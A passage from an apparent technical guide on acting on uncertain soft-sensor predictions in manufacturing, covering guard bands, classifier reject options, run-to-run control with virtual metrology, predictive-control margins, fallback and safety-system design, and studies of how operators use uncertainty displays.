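The 99% interval has the fewest escapes of the rules that accept some batches untested, but it costs slightly more than the 90% interval because it tests about 200 batches whose risk is below 1%. The rule based on the normal curve is the cheapest, provided the curve is right about rare large errors, but 99 calibration batches are too few to check this on the resin line. The ranks alone guarantee at most 98% coverage for D's margin of 30, because at least one calibration error was larger. The risk could therefore be 2%, and accepting D would then cost 400 euros on average. Not relying on the normal curve costs about 20,000 euros more per 1,000 batches, which the plant can reduce by collecting more calibration batches.

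A laboratory result needs a guard band as well. If the viscometer has a standard uncertainty of 2 mPa·s, the supplier can show conformity at the default level only for results up to 476.7 mPa·s. Under the same standard, a customer with an equally good instrument can prove a violation only above 483.3 mPa·s, so a result of 478 mPa·s proves neither. Both limits follow a principle summarized by the Bureau of Indian Standards, that the uncertainty counts against whoever is trying to prove conformity or a violation.

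### Whether a prediction can count as a measurement

These rules assume a measuring instrument, but a soft sensor is a model. Schmitt (2024), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, argues that quality managers can treat the two alike if the model's predictions come with an uncertainty estimate. The standard procedure for measurements starts with a formula that links the input quantities to the measured one. Each input is given a probability distribution, and these are propagated through the formula to produce a value with a coverage interval. A probabilistic model also returns a value and a distribution, so the plant could inspect every part virtually and physically measure only a small sample.

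Schmitt considers models without such a distribution unsuitable, because working out their uncertainty afterwards is impractical when they have thousands or millions of parameters. Conformal prediction weakens this objection because it works with any model.

Guard bands are calculated the same way for predictions as for measurements, but the evidence behind the interval is different. OIML assumes that all recognized significant systematic effects have already been corrected. Drift in a soft sensor can add a new systematic error that nobody can correct until laboratory results reveal it.

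A prediction interval can replace measurement uncertainty only if the batch has no flag and recent laboratory results confirm its coverage. The customer should also agree to this substitution in writing, since the default rules of ISO 14253-1 cover physical measurements of workpieces and equipment.

### Rejecting unclear and unfamiliar cases

Many factory models sort products into categories such as good and defective instead of predicting a number. For these, researchers developed the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's work in 1957. With two categories, Chow's rule compares the probability of each with the cost of rejection, c, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it as follows, where p is the probability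 that the item is good:

$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{good} & p>1-c\\ \text{reject} & c\le p\le 1-c\\ \text{defective} & p<c\end{cases}$$

If a test costs 200 euros and an escape costs 20,000, c is 0.01 and the rule accepts an item only when it is more than 99% likely to be good, the same threshold as before.

Chow's rule in this form assumes that both kinds of error cost the same. In a plant, scrapping a good batch usually costs less than releasing a bad one. If scrapping a good batch costs 5,000 euros and a test costs 200 euros, scrapping without a test pays only when the chance that the batch is good is below 200/5,000, or 4%. This threshold also applies to intervals that lie entirely outside the specification, which the resin line's rule doesn't cover. Under the normal curve, a batch predicted at 500 mPa·s would have about a 3.5% chance of being good, so the plant could scrap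 it untested. The saving is so small that testing it would also be reasonable.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot tell which answer is right, from novelty rejection, where the case differs from the training data. The resin line tests batches B and D because they are ambiguous, and holds C because it is novel. Draft Annex 22 to the EU's rules for medicine makers, covered later, provides for an "undecided" result.

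Some systems add a step between an automatic decision and a full review. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026) proposes such a step for defect patterns on semiconductor wafers when two diagnoses form a meaningful pair. The engineer then has a short list to check instead of an unexplained rejection.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is a separate component that surrounds an existing model and estimates the probability that the model will fail in each case. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) stresses that this estimate is meaningful only if "failure" is defined. For the resin line, a failure could be a prediction inside the specification when the laboratory result is outside it. The wrapper considers three sources of failure: the model's own errors under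 good conditions, poor input quality, and use outside the intended scope.

The wrapper checks input quality and scope separately. A decision tree groups cases by factors such as sensor age or signal noise, and each leaf gives the uncertainty for its group. These factors may include information that the main model never receives. A scope model estimates the chance that a case falls outside the intended application, for example because of a new supplier. The wrapper then combines both results into one estimate, as *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes.

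Adding the two probabilities gives an upper bound, because the chance that at least one of two things goes wrong cannot exceed the sum of their chances. If a resin batch belongs to a leaf with a failure risk of 0.6% and has a 0.5% chance of being out of scope, the bound is 1.1% and the batch goes to the laboratory, although it would have passed on either figure alone.

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) lists wrappers and conformal prediction as methods that can give statistical guarantees. For a wrapper to guarantee with 95% confidence that a leaf's failure risk is below 1%, the plant needs 299 independent cases in that leaf with no failures. The resin line has only 99 calibration batches, so wrappers are better suited to high-volume inspection.

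The scope estimate is also hard to validate. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes a score that compares groups of new images with the training data and converts the distance into an expected error rate. For a traffic-sign model, groups of traffic signs scored from 0 to 0.11 and groups of house numbers from 0.88 to 1, but house numbers are an easy test. The gap was smaller but still clear for a model that detects people, where familiar images scored up to 0.15 and street scenes from another data set scored 0.43 to 0.47. The traffic-sign calibration used groups of 50 images. If the resin line needed 50 batches for one score, it would have to ship or hold two days' production before it could judge a new supplier.

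### How many errors abstention prevents

In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026) measured how errors fall as a model abstains more often. They added an output that lets a classifier abstain and tested it on 266,170 medical device reports from a US regulator's database. When the classifier abstained on 10% of the reports, the error rate on the rest fell by 48%. At about 30% abstention, accuracy on the rest was nearly perfect. On synthetic manufacturing data, abstaining on 9% of decisions reduced the risk by up to 63%.

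If the 48% is the reduction in the error rate among the remaining reports, the classifier still makes 0.9 × 0.52, or 47%, of its original errors, and the rejected tenth contained about 53% of them. Rejecting a random tenth would have caught only 10%, so the classifier was good at identifying doubtful cases.

These figures don't directly estimate how many escapes a plant would avoid, because the reports concern devices already on the market and the manufacturing data are artificial. Butt and colleagues attribute the benefit to handling epistemic uncertainty, but in their illustrative example most rejected cases lie near the boundaries between categories, so they are ambiguous rather than novel. A similar classifier on the resin line might therefore reject B and still accept C.

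A badly chosen threshold can make checking cost more than the errors it prevents. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies surface defects automatically only when its confidence is at least 90% and clearly above that of the second choice. It sent 87.78% of the test images to a person and classified the other 33 correctly. These figures imply 270 images, so people had to review 237 to catch the model's only two errors. At the resin line's prices, this would mean spending 47,400 euros on tests to avoid escapes worth 40,000.

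The 33 correct decisions are weak evidence of safety, because with a true error rate of almost 9%, 33 decisions in a row would still all be correct one time in twenty. Only four of the 270 images had a second choice within 10 percentage points of the first, so the 90% confidence threshold caused nearly all the reviews. A model that is right on 268 of 270 images but seldom reports 90% confidence is underconfident. The paper lists probability calibration and a better choice of thresholds as future work. Calibration should come first, because a cost-based threshold works only if the probabilities are right.

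## Letting a controller act on an uncertain prediction

Staff can check a doubtful prediction about a finished batch with a laboratory test, but a controller changes the next batch based on a prediction that no one has reviewed yet. That change also alters the process that produced the calibration data, so the prediction intervals may no longer have their stated coverage.

### How control changes the data

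Suppose a controller on the resin line adjusts the solvent feed before each batch until the predicted viscosity is 440 mPa·s. In the earlier cost comparison, the standard deviation was 8.7 for the predictions and 11 for their errors, which gave about 14 for the laboratory results. The controller removes the variation that the soft sensor can predict, so the resin becomes more uniform and the standard deviation of the laboratory results falls to 11. But the predictions now hardly vary, so their correlation with the laboratory results falls to about zero. An engineer who judged the soft sensor by that correlation would reject it, even though its errors are no larger than before.

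Retraining on such data is risky too. If thicker raw material makes the controller add solvent, the two effects cancel, and in the records solvent varies while viscosity stays the same. A model without data on the raw material could learn from these records that solvent has no effect. Engineers can prevent this by making small, random changes to the solvent feed, though this makes the resin slightly less uniform.

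The intervals need new calibration batches as well, because the 99 old ones come from a line that ran without this controller. Many plants first run a controller in shadow mode, where it calculates its moves but cannot carry them out. That tests the software and the predictions, but not whether the predictions stay accurate once the moves change the process. The engineers therefore have to collect the new batches while the controller is running the process, with small moves and frequent laboratory tests.

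### Run-to-run control

Chip makers have the most experience with this problem. Run-to-run control changes a machine's recipe between runs, and a run can be a single wafer or a lot of, say, 25. In chemical mechanical polishing, which grinds a film on the wafer down to a target thickness, the controller usually adjusts the polishing time. It keeps a running estimate of how far the machine deviates from its model, using the same exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) as the control chart described earlier:

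$$\eta_{k+1}=\alpha\,(y_k-A\,u_k)+(1-\alpha)\,\eta_k,\qquad u_{k+1}=\frac{T-\eta_{k+1}}{A}$$

Here y is the amount of film removed from wafer k, u is the polishing time, A is the model's assumed removal rate, and T is the amount to remove. The offset η is the estimated extra removal, and the gain α, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly the latest wafer influences this estimate.

If the factory measures only one wafer per lot, virtual metrology has to supply y for the others. The controller should use a smaller gain for a prediction than for a measurement, and the size of the reduction should depend on how reliable the prediction is. National Cheng Kung University's patent *Advanced process control system and method utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index* calculates the reduction from two indices.

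The reliance index (RI) compares the prediction with that of a second model, which uses a different algorithm but the same historical data. It is the overlap between two bell curves, one centred on each prediction. After both predictions have been converted to standard deviations of the historical measurements, z₁ and z₂, each curve has a standard deviation of 1, so the overlap is:

$$\text{RI}=2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|z_1-z_2|}{2}\right)$$

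Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Identical predictions give an RI of 1, and a gap of half a standard deviation gives 0.80. The factory derives the minimum RI from the largest error it can tolerate. On the resin line, with a tolerable error of 11 mPa·s and a standard deviation of 14, the minimum would be about 0.69. Because the curves have a fixed width, the index measures only how closely the models agree, which, as with an ensemble, does not show that they are right.

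The global similarity index (GSI) measures how far the process data are from the training data. It is Hotelling's T² with all components kept, divided by the number of process variables, so it averages about 1 on the training data. The default limit is lenient, at two to three times the highest GSI in the training data. Because the GSI keeps every component, it also has the noise problem described earlier for T².

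The patent combines the two indices in one rule for the gain. α₁ is the gain for a real measurement and α₂ the gain for a prediction:

$$\alpha_2=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if RI is too low or GSI too high}\\ \text{RI}\times\alpha_1 & \text{for the first 25 wafers after maintenance}\\ (1-\text{RI})\times\alpha_1 & \text{for later wafers}\end{cases}$$

In an invented example, a machine has to remove 1,000 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The model assumes 20 ångströms per second, so the polishing time is 50 seconds. The offset is zero, and virtual metrology then predicts that the machine removed 1,040. With α₁ at 0.35 and an RI of 0.80, the next polishing time depends on how the controller treats that value:

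| Treatment of the 1,040 | Gain | New offset (ångströms) | Next polishing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a real measurement | 0.35 | 14.0 | 49.30 |
| As a prediction soon after maintenance | 0.28 | 11.2 | 49.44 |
| As a prediction later on | 0.07 | 2.8 | 49.86 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0 | 50.00 |

A small gain delays a wrong correction but does not prevent it. If virtual metrology always reads 40 ångströms too high, a gain of 0.07 still builds 82% of that error into the offset within 24 wafers. A real measurement then removes only 35% of the accumulated offset. The factory should also use that measurement to correct the virtual metrology model, or the same error will build up again.

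### The effect on process capability

Researchers at National Cheng Kung University tested the rule on a simulated polishing machine with a specification of 2,800 ± 150 ångströms. Each of five rounds covered 600 wafers between two maintenance stops. They measured Cpk, a version of the capability index that accounts for centring. It is the distance from the process mean to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations.

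| Data for the controller | Average Cpk | Cpk in the worst round |
|---|---|---|
| Real measurement of every wafer | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Predictions without a reliability check | 1.65 | 1.31 |
| Predictions with gain RI × α₁ | 1.72 | 1.49 |
| Predictions with gain (1 − RI) × α₁ | 1.80 | 1.38 |
| Predictions with the switching rule | 1.78 | 1.55 |

For a centred process, raising Cpk from 1.65 to 1.78 means reducing the standard deviation from about 30 to 28 ångströms. The checks also prevented some visible mistakes. At wafer 50, an extra disturbance made the predicted final thickness too high, and the unchecked controller overcorrected and made the next wafer too thin. At wafer 349, only the GSI exceeded its limit, so a check based on the RI alone would have accepted the bad prediction.

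However, the results do not show that the reliance index should set the gain after the first 25 wafers. The gain is then 1 − RI, so it is zero when the models agree perfectly, and the least reliable predictions that pass the check have the most influence. The stated reason is that a stable process needs only small corrections. A small constant gain would also keep corrections small, but the simulation did not include one.

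Kao, Cheng and colleagues (2013) describe the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Run-to-run control utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index*, and warn that using an unreliable prediction can be worse than using none. Simulation results for individual wafers support this, but none of the five simulated cases relied solely on one measured wafer per lot, so the comparison does not show when virtual metrology is worth using.

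A single Gaussian process model can provide both a prediction and an estimate of its reliability. *Gaussian Process Regression for Virtual Metrology-enabled Run-to-Run Control in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Wan and McLoone, 2017) used the model's variance to adjust the controller's gain, and in a polishing case study this gave better control than methods that ignored reliability. Uncertainty can also help decide which wafers to measure, an approach called dynamic sampling. *A Comparative Study of Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Methods and Novel Algorithmic Framework* (Han, Miller and colleagues, 2025) combined uncertainty estimates with dynamic sampling on public polishing data. The combined method tracked drift and needed fewer measurements to keep the model accurate.

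Published results from factories are harder to interpret. Compound Semiconductor's *Improve Deposition & Process Control With Minimal Metrology Overhead*, an article by a software vendor, reports a 72% higher Cpk one month after a polishing controller went into production, but that controller used real measurements of five wafers. Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 20* reports that the memory maker SK hynix improved process variability by about 29% by combining virtual metrology with process control in film deposition. The figure comes from the companies. The article also describes use in process control as a planned expansion, so it is unclear how directly the predictions changed recipes.

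### When measurements arrive late

Late measurements can make a controller unstable. With a gain of 0.35 and immediate measurements, the corrections settle as long as the machine responds less than 5.7 times as strongly as the model assumes. If every measurement arrives one wafer late, the limit falls to 3.9, and with very long delays it approaches 2. Beyond the limit, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

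These limits assume a constant delay. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) notes that almost all earlier work on such controllers made the same assumption, although laboratory queues vary. Virtual metrology avoids the delay for routine corrections, but its own errors still go uncorrected until a real measurement arrives.

### Predictive control with a margin

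Run-to-run control reacts to the last result, whereas model predictive control plans ahead. The controller predicts the effect of several possible sequences of moves, chooses the best one that keeps the process within its limits, carries out only the first move, and then plans again. To allow for errors, engineers tighten the limits by a margin, also called a back-off:

$$y_{\min}+c\,\sigma_i\;\le\;\hat y_i\;\le\;y_{\max}-c\,\sigma_i$$

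Here ŷ is the prediction i steps ahead, σ is its standard deviation, and c is 2.33 for a 1% risk, as in the earlier guard band.

Suppose the resin line makes one batch an hour, its viscosity is 440 mPa·s at normal speed, and every extra 1% of speed adds 2 mPa·s. The controller runs the line as fast as the upper limit of 480 allows:

| Margin (mPa·s) | Highest permitted prediction | Extra throughput |
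|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 20% |
| 18, from the 90% interval | 462 | 11% |
| 25.6, for a 1% risk under the normal curve | 454.4 | 7.2% |
| 31, from the 99% interval | 449 | 4.5% |

The 99% interval reduces throughput by 15.5 percentage points, or almost four batches a day. But without a margin, about half of all batches would be too thick, so much of the lost output would have been unsaleable anyway. A more accurate soft sensor would allow a smaller margin and more output, so the plant can calculate what better predictions are worth.

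A margin can also leave the controller with no permitted move. If the resin line's errors accumulate independently, the margin for a 1% risk grows from 25.6 one step ahead to 36 after two steps and 44 after three. The specification extends only 40 either side of its centre, so no prediction three steps ahead can satisfy both limits. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes this problem for controllers that guard against every possible disturbance, however unlikely. Limits that only have to hold with a chosen probability, such as 99%, are less restrictive and suit chemical processes that can tolerate occasional small violations.

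*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) uses soft constraints, which permit a violation at a penalty so that the controller can always find a move. It also tests the performance of the complete loop statistically, which is a better check than testing the predictions alone because it includes the effect of the controller's moves.

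Choosing the margin is difficult because the controller searches for favourable predictions. Suppose ten possible settings would all give the same true viscosity, and their prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 11 mPa·s. The setting with the lowest predicted viscosity will on average be about 17 mPa·s thicker than predicted. Its true viscosity will be above the upper end of its 90% interval about 41% of the time, instead of 5%. Similar settings usually share much of their error, so the real effect should be smaller, but intervals that are correct for ordinary batches can still miss the true value noticeably more often when a controller selects the settings.

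Some newer methods choose the margin from data. Vogel, Carron and colleagues use conformal prediction to cover whole sequences of errors in linear systems without assuming a distribution for the disturbances. The method in *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2025) adjusts the margin while the controller runs, so the data include the effects of control. In numerical experiments, it had a lower average cost than three other approaches. *Control of a Dynamic Bioreactor with Automated Back-Off Calculating Nonlinear MPC* (Dobler and Jäschke, 2026) compares a controller that sets its margins automatically with an ordinary one in a reactor case study.

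### The fallback ladder

Stopping the line for every wide prediction interval would be too expensive, so a controller's fallback should have several levels. The triggers below are examples and assume the controller adjusts the resin line's solvent feed.

| Level | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the move | Interval wider than usual | Change the solvent feed by at most 1% per batch |
| Freeze | Deviation flag or missing reading | Keep the last solvent setting that a laboratory result supported |
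| Conventional control | Flag on three batches in a row, or a laboratory result outside its interval | Control temperature and feed ratio without the viscosity estimate |
| Stop | Conventional control cannot hold the line within its limits | Shut the line down in a planned sequence |

The engineers should limit both the size of each move and the total distance from the last setting that the laboratory confirmed, because ten moves of 1% in the same direction add up to more than 10%. The last confirmed setting is at least four batches old because of the laboratory delay.

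A freeze is equivalent to zero gain in run-to-run control. It prevents a bad prediction from causing a new error, but it cannot respond to real disturbances, so it should last only a few batches. Conventional control can respond to changes in temperature and flow, but the viscosity will vary more. Stopping also has dangers, because resin left in a hot reactor may continue to react.

The plant must also be able to go straight to a lower level. If the thermometer fails, for example, a controller limited in the size of its moves would still follow the wrong reading, only more slowly.

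### Switching without a jump

An abrupt switch to the conventional controller can disturb the process more than the doubtful prediction would have. If the solvent valve is 46% open at the switch, but the conventional controller has been idle and calculates 40%, the valve would jump by 6 percentage points.

A conventional controller usually adds a proportional part, which depends on the current error, to an integral part, which builds up from past errors. If the proportional part is 2 at the switch, the system sets the integral part to 44, so the output starts at 46 and the controller moves the valve gradually from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. The soft-sensor controller also needs it when it takes over again.

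A single threshold can also cause chattering, where the controller repeatedly switches its corrections on and off. With the patent's minimum RI of 0.70, an RI of 0.71 soon after maintenance gives a gain of about 0.25, and an RI of 0.69 gives zero. If the index fluctuates around 0.70, the corrections can switch on or off with every wafer. Separate thresholds for stopping and resuming prevent most of this. For example, the controller could stop using predictions when the RI falls below 0.70 and resume only after five wafers in a row above 0.80.

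Separate thresholds don't help if the controller causes the deviation. Suppose it raises the resin line's speed to 110%, where no training batch ran, and the deviation flag triggers the fallback. The line returns to normal speed, the flag clears, and the controller takes over and speeds up again. The engineers should limit the controller to speeds that the training data cover, and require a person's approval before it resumes control after a deviation flag.

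That person also needs recent laboratory results, but a few consecutive results inside the 90% intervals are weak evidence that the intervals are correct. If they are correct, five consecutive results fall inside them 59% of the time. If true coverage has fallen to 70%, this still happens 17% of the time. The plant should therefore find the cause of the fallback before beginning again with small moves.

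### Keeping the safety system independent

None of these fallbacks replaces the safety system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts the plant down when, for example, the pressure becomes dangerous. The international standard for such systems in the process industries, IEC 61511, grades each safety function by its probability of failing when needed and requires engineers to assess whether the control system and the safety system could fail together.

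Suppose a control fault on the resin line causes dangerous pressure once in ten years, and the safety system fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, they coincide about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose one in ten of these control faults comes from a thermometer that the safety system also needs. When that thermometer fails, both systems fail, so the combined failure occurs about once in 90 years.

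A safety system that used the soft sensor or its uncertainty estimate would create this kind of dependence. If a thermometer sticks at a normal value, the model can produce an ordinary prediction with a narrow interval and no flag while the reactor overheats. The calibration data also contain no dangerous batches, so they cannot show how the model behaves in an emergency. A wide interval may prompt an additional, earlier shutdown, but a narrow one must never delay or block the safety system.

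ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The resin line is the second case, and engineers can design its safety system by established methods. For AI inside a safety function, the report classifies AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can cover them. It gives guidance but no binding requirements, and its successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add requirements and worked examples.

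### Controllers in running plants

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, AI agents from the automation company Yokogawa control a unit that removes acid gases. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, Yokogawa trained the agents on a plant simulator, tested them against many disturbances, and introduced them one subsection at a time. It left the plant's existing safety and interlock functions intact. Preliminary company figures show that the unit uses 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less power.

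The agents learned a control strategy by trial and error in the simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. According to the account, they can adapt to situations not explicitly included in training. It describes no uncertainty estimate or deviation flag that would show when the agents are in such a situation, and savings in normal operation are not evidence that they can adapt to one.

Yokogawa made this type of control a standard function of its CENTUM control system on 19 November 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written summary published without human review. The new version also includes a soft sensor that displays how much each variable contributes to its estimate. These contributions can help an operator understand a prediction, but they don't show how far off it could be.

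In the published method of Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, operators review each recommendation from an AI model before they change anything. The company is also developing automatic transfer of the models' results to the control system. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports in November 2026 that the company's models recommend operating conditions at sites in Marl and Antwerp within seconds. In one distillation process, average daily steam use fell by 6% after operators received a dashboard based on such a model in late 2024, while the product stayed within its specification.

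## Human review and the correction of wrong decisions

Evonik's operators review every recommendation, but the resin line's staff step in only when its rule does not accept a batch, so they have to deal with batches B and C while nobody looks at batch A. A reviewer can catch a wrong prediction only with the right information, enough time and the authority to overrule the system. Bad batches that the rule accepts never reach a reviewer, so the plant needs another way to find and correct them.

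### What a reviewer needs to see

A confidence score alone is of little help. *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, a master's thesis (Ljungberg and Kjellberg, 2026), describes interviews with six operators at a Swedish paper mill and a test of a prototype display with four. The prototype forecast the brightness of bleached pulp and showed a confidence of 42%. The operators wanted to know whether the forecast lay within the acceptable range around the target and why the system was unsure, for instance because of too little data, seasonal changes in the raw material or badly calibrated sensors. A fairly new operator at another mill asked for similar past problems and how colleagues had solved them.

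One operator said in an interview that showing the system's past accuracy would create a false sense of security because conditions keep changing, but in the later test it was among the features operators valued most. The thesis records what a few operators wanted and does not measure whether their decisions improved.

For the two doubtful resin batches, a display on these lines would contain the following:

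| | Batch B | Batch C |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval against the limits of 400 and 480 | 450 to 486, which is 6 too high | 424 to 460, inside, but possibly not valid |
| Reason for the review | Interval crosses the upper limit | SPE of 14.2 against a limit of 6.0, new supplier |
| Similar past cases | The five nearest batches, with predictions and laboratory results | None from this supplier |

The software should pick similar cases by a fixed rule, such as distance in the sensor readings, and show both good and bad ones. An empty field shows the reviewer that there is no experience to draw on. Lukas (2024), in *Uncertainty PERMEATED*, names poor interpretability and auditability as main obstacles to wider use of data-driven machine monitoring.

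Operators' authority to act matters as much as the information they have. At the paper mill, less experienced operators followed the standard recipe or called the shift leader, while experienced ones departed from the recipe when they thought it was wrong. If only a newcomer is on duty at night, batch C may wait until morning or be released on a guess. The resin maker could let any operator hold a batch or order a test, but require a process engineer to release a held batch, because a wrong release costs far more than an unnecessary test. The law also requires human oversight of some systems, as discussed later.

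### How many cases a person can handle

Control rooms already have rules for how often a system may interrupt an operator. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires operator action. Many alarms in practice don't meet this definition. On the day Ljungberg and Kjellberg watched operators, most alarms needed no corrective action, and the operators just cleared them.

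Emerson, a maker of control systems, gives a target of fewer than 288 alarms per operator per day, or 12 an hour, and calls for action above 432 a day. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, plants take such figures largely from the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 and from EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of equipment users. ABB, another maker, cites a stricter EEMUA benchmark of less than one alarm in ten minutes, or 144 a day, during steady operation. Plants should check these numbers against the current edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

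The earlier cost comparison gives the share of resin batches that each rule sends for testing. The next table converts these shares into daily counts, first for the resin line's one batch an hour and then for a soft sensor that makes a prediction every minute.

| Source of the warning | Share of predictions | Per day at one an hour | Per day at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% interval crosses a limit | 1.1% | 0.3 | 16 |
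| Risk above 1% under the normal curve | 9.8% | 2.4 | 141 |
| 99% interval crosses a limit | 30.1% | 7.2 | 433 |
| False deviation flags | 2% | 0.5 | 29 |

With one prediction a minute, the 99% interval alone would raise more alarms than Emerson's action limit sets for all of an operator's alarms combined. The true number would be lower, because an interval that stays across the predicted variable's limit for an hour should raise one alarm instead of 60. Even so, a confidence level that suits batch release can be unusable for a live display.

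At one batch an hour, the alarm limits are not a problem, but review time may be. If each review takes 20 minutes, the 99% rule and the false flags together require about two and a half hours of work a day. Laboratory capacity is a tighter limit. If the laboratory can run only one four-hour test at a time, it completes six a day, while the 99% rule requires 7.2. The queue then grows by more than one batch a day, and eventually somebody will release batches without waiting for the result. The plant has to add laboratory capacity or choose a rule that requires no more than six tests a day.

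Daily averages also hide bursts of alarms. IChemE's example of an alarm flood is more than ten alarms in ten minutes, with the flood ending when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. According to Chemical Engineering, operators may be able to handle ten alarms in ten minutes briefly, but only if the alarms are simple. Deciding whether to trust a prediction is not simple. If 12 soft sensors use the same thermometer and it fails, they could raise 12 flags at once. The system should combine them into a single alarm that names the thermometer.

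### Experiments on uncertainty displays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment. Workers at a Siemens electronics factory each judged 200 product images, making 9,600 decisions in total. Every worker saw a reference image and the AI's quality score, from 0 for almost certainly defective to 100 for almost certainly faultless. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap showing where the AI located a possible defect. The table gives the results in per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on defective and on faultless products.

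| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Defects found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | |

Workers who saw only the AI's score missed 18% of the defects, compared with 7% for the AI alone, so adding a person made the inspection worse. Workers who also saw the heatmap did slightly better than the AI alone. Both groups took about five seconds per image, so the heatmap did not slow them down.

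A heatmap lets a worker look at the marked spot and see whether there is a defect. An explanation of a viscosity prediction is much harder to check, because nobody can see from a list of temperatures and pressures whether resin is too thick. Even for images, the benefit isn't guaranteed. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* reports two simulated inspections in a chocolate factory. Highlighting made people faster, but its effect on errors depended heavily on how accurate the AI and the highlights were.

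The evidence on prediction intervals comes from other kinds of work. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 16 hospital staff used staffing forecasts with and without 95% intervals. The intervals lowered their average confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Their answers about which days needed action hardly changed, with F1 scores of 0.96 without intervals and 0.94 with them. They scored only 0.38 when naming the days with the lowest uncertainty and 0.31 when naming those with the highest, so many of them misread the width of the intervals. Adding a chart of past forecasts and outcomes helped them identify the days with the highest uncertainty but not the lowest. The study can't show whether intervals improve decisions, because the screen already highlighted the days that needed action.

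An experiment with wind forecasts comes closer to the resin line's combination of an interval and a flag. For *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) recruited 923 members of the public for three studies. Participants saw a forecast with a 50% interval and decided whether to shut off a power line before strong wind could start a fire. Some charts also stated how confident the forecasters were. These statements changed people's decisions, and several graphic versions worked about as well as text. But the outcomes that determined participants' bonuses followed the interval alone, so using the confidence statements could not earn them more. People evidently notice a second signal, but these studies don't show whether they use it well.

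Fygenson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people acted more cautiously with a 95% interval than with a 50% interval, probably because they checked whether the interval crossed the danger line. A reviewer might likewise accept batch D after seeing its 90% interval but send it to the laboratory after seeing its 99% interval, although the prediction is the same. The plant should therefore choose one interval level based on its costs and display only the interval at that level.

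Colours have a similar problem. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to match replies to customer emails. The AI ranked the replies and marked each with a decimal number or a traffic light. It ranked the wrong reply first for two of the ten emails. In one of these cases, the correct reply had a red light or a score of 0.24, and 84% of the traffic-light group answered correctly, compared with 96% of the number group. In the other, the two leading replies had yellow lights or scores of 0.57 and 0.43, and 88% of the traffic-light group answered correctly, compared with 66% of the number group. Whether the colours helped or misled people depended on where the boundaries between them fell. On the resin line, yellow could mean that an interval crosses the limit by 1 mPa·s or by 20, so the display should also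 give the numbers.

Models that choose between categories can show a conformal prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated frequency. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such sets on 450 people, who labelled photographs, emotions in comments or types of names. One group had no help, another always saw three suggestions, and a third saw conformal sets, which were shorter when the model was more certain. People answered more accurately with conformal sets than with three suggestions in all three tasks, although both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three suggestions, but the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time. The model was also more accurate than the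 assisted people in one of the other two tasks.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang and Kamali (2024) found that the sets offered no advantage on easy images but some on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against drawing general conclusions about coverage levels or methods from a single experiment. Cresswell and colleagues leave numerical predictions, such as viscosity, to future research.

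More recent results also conflict. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing people the AI's confidence led them to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, still far below the AI's own accuracy of about 76%. Explanations then increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

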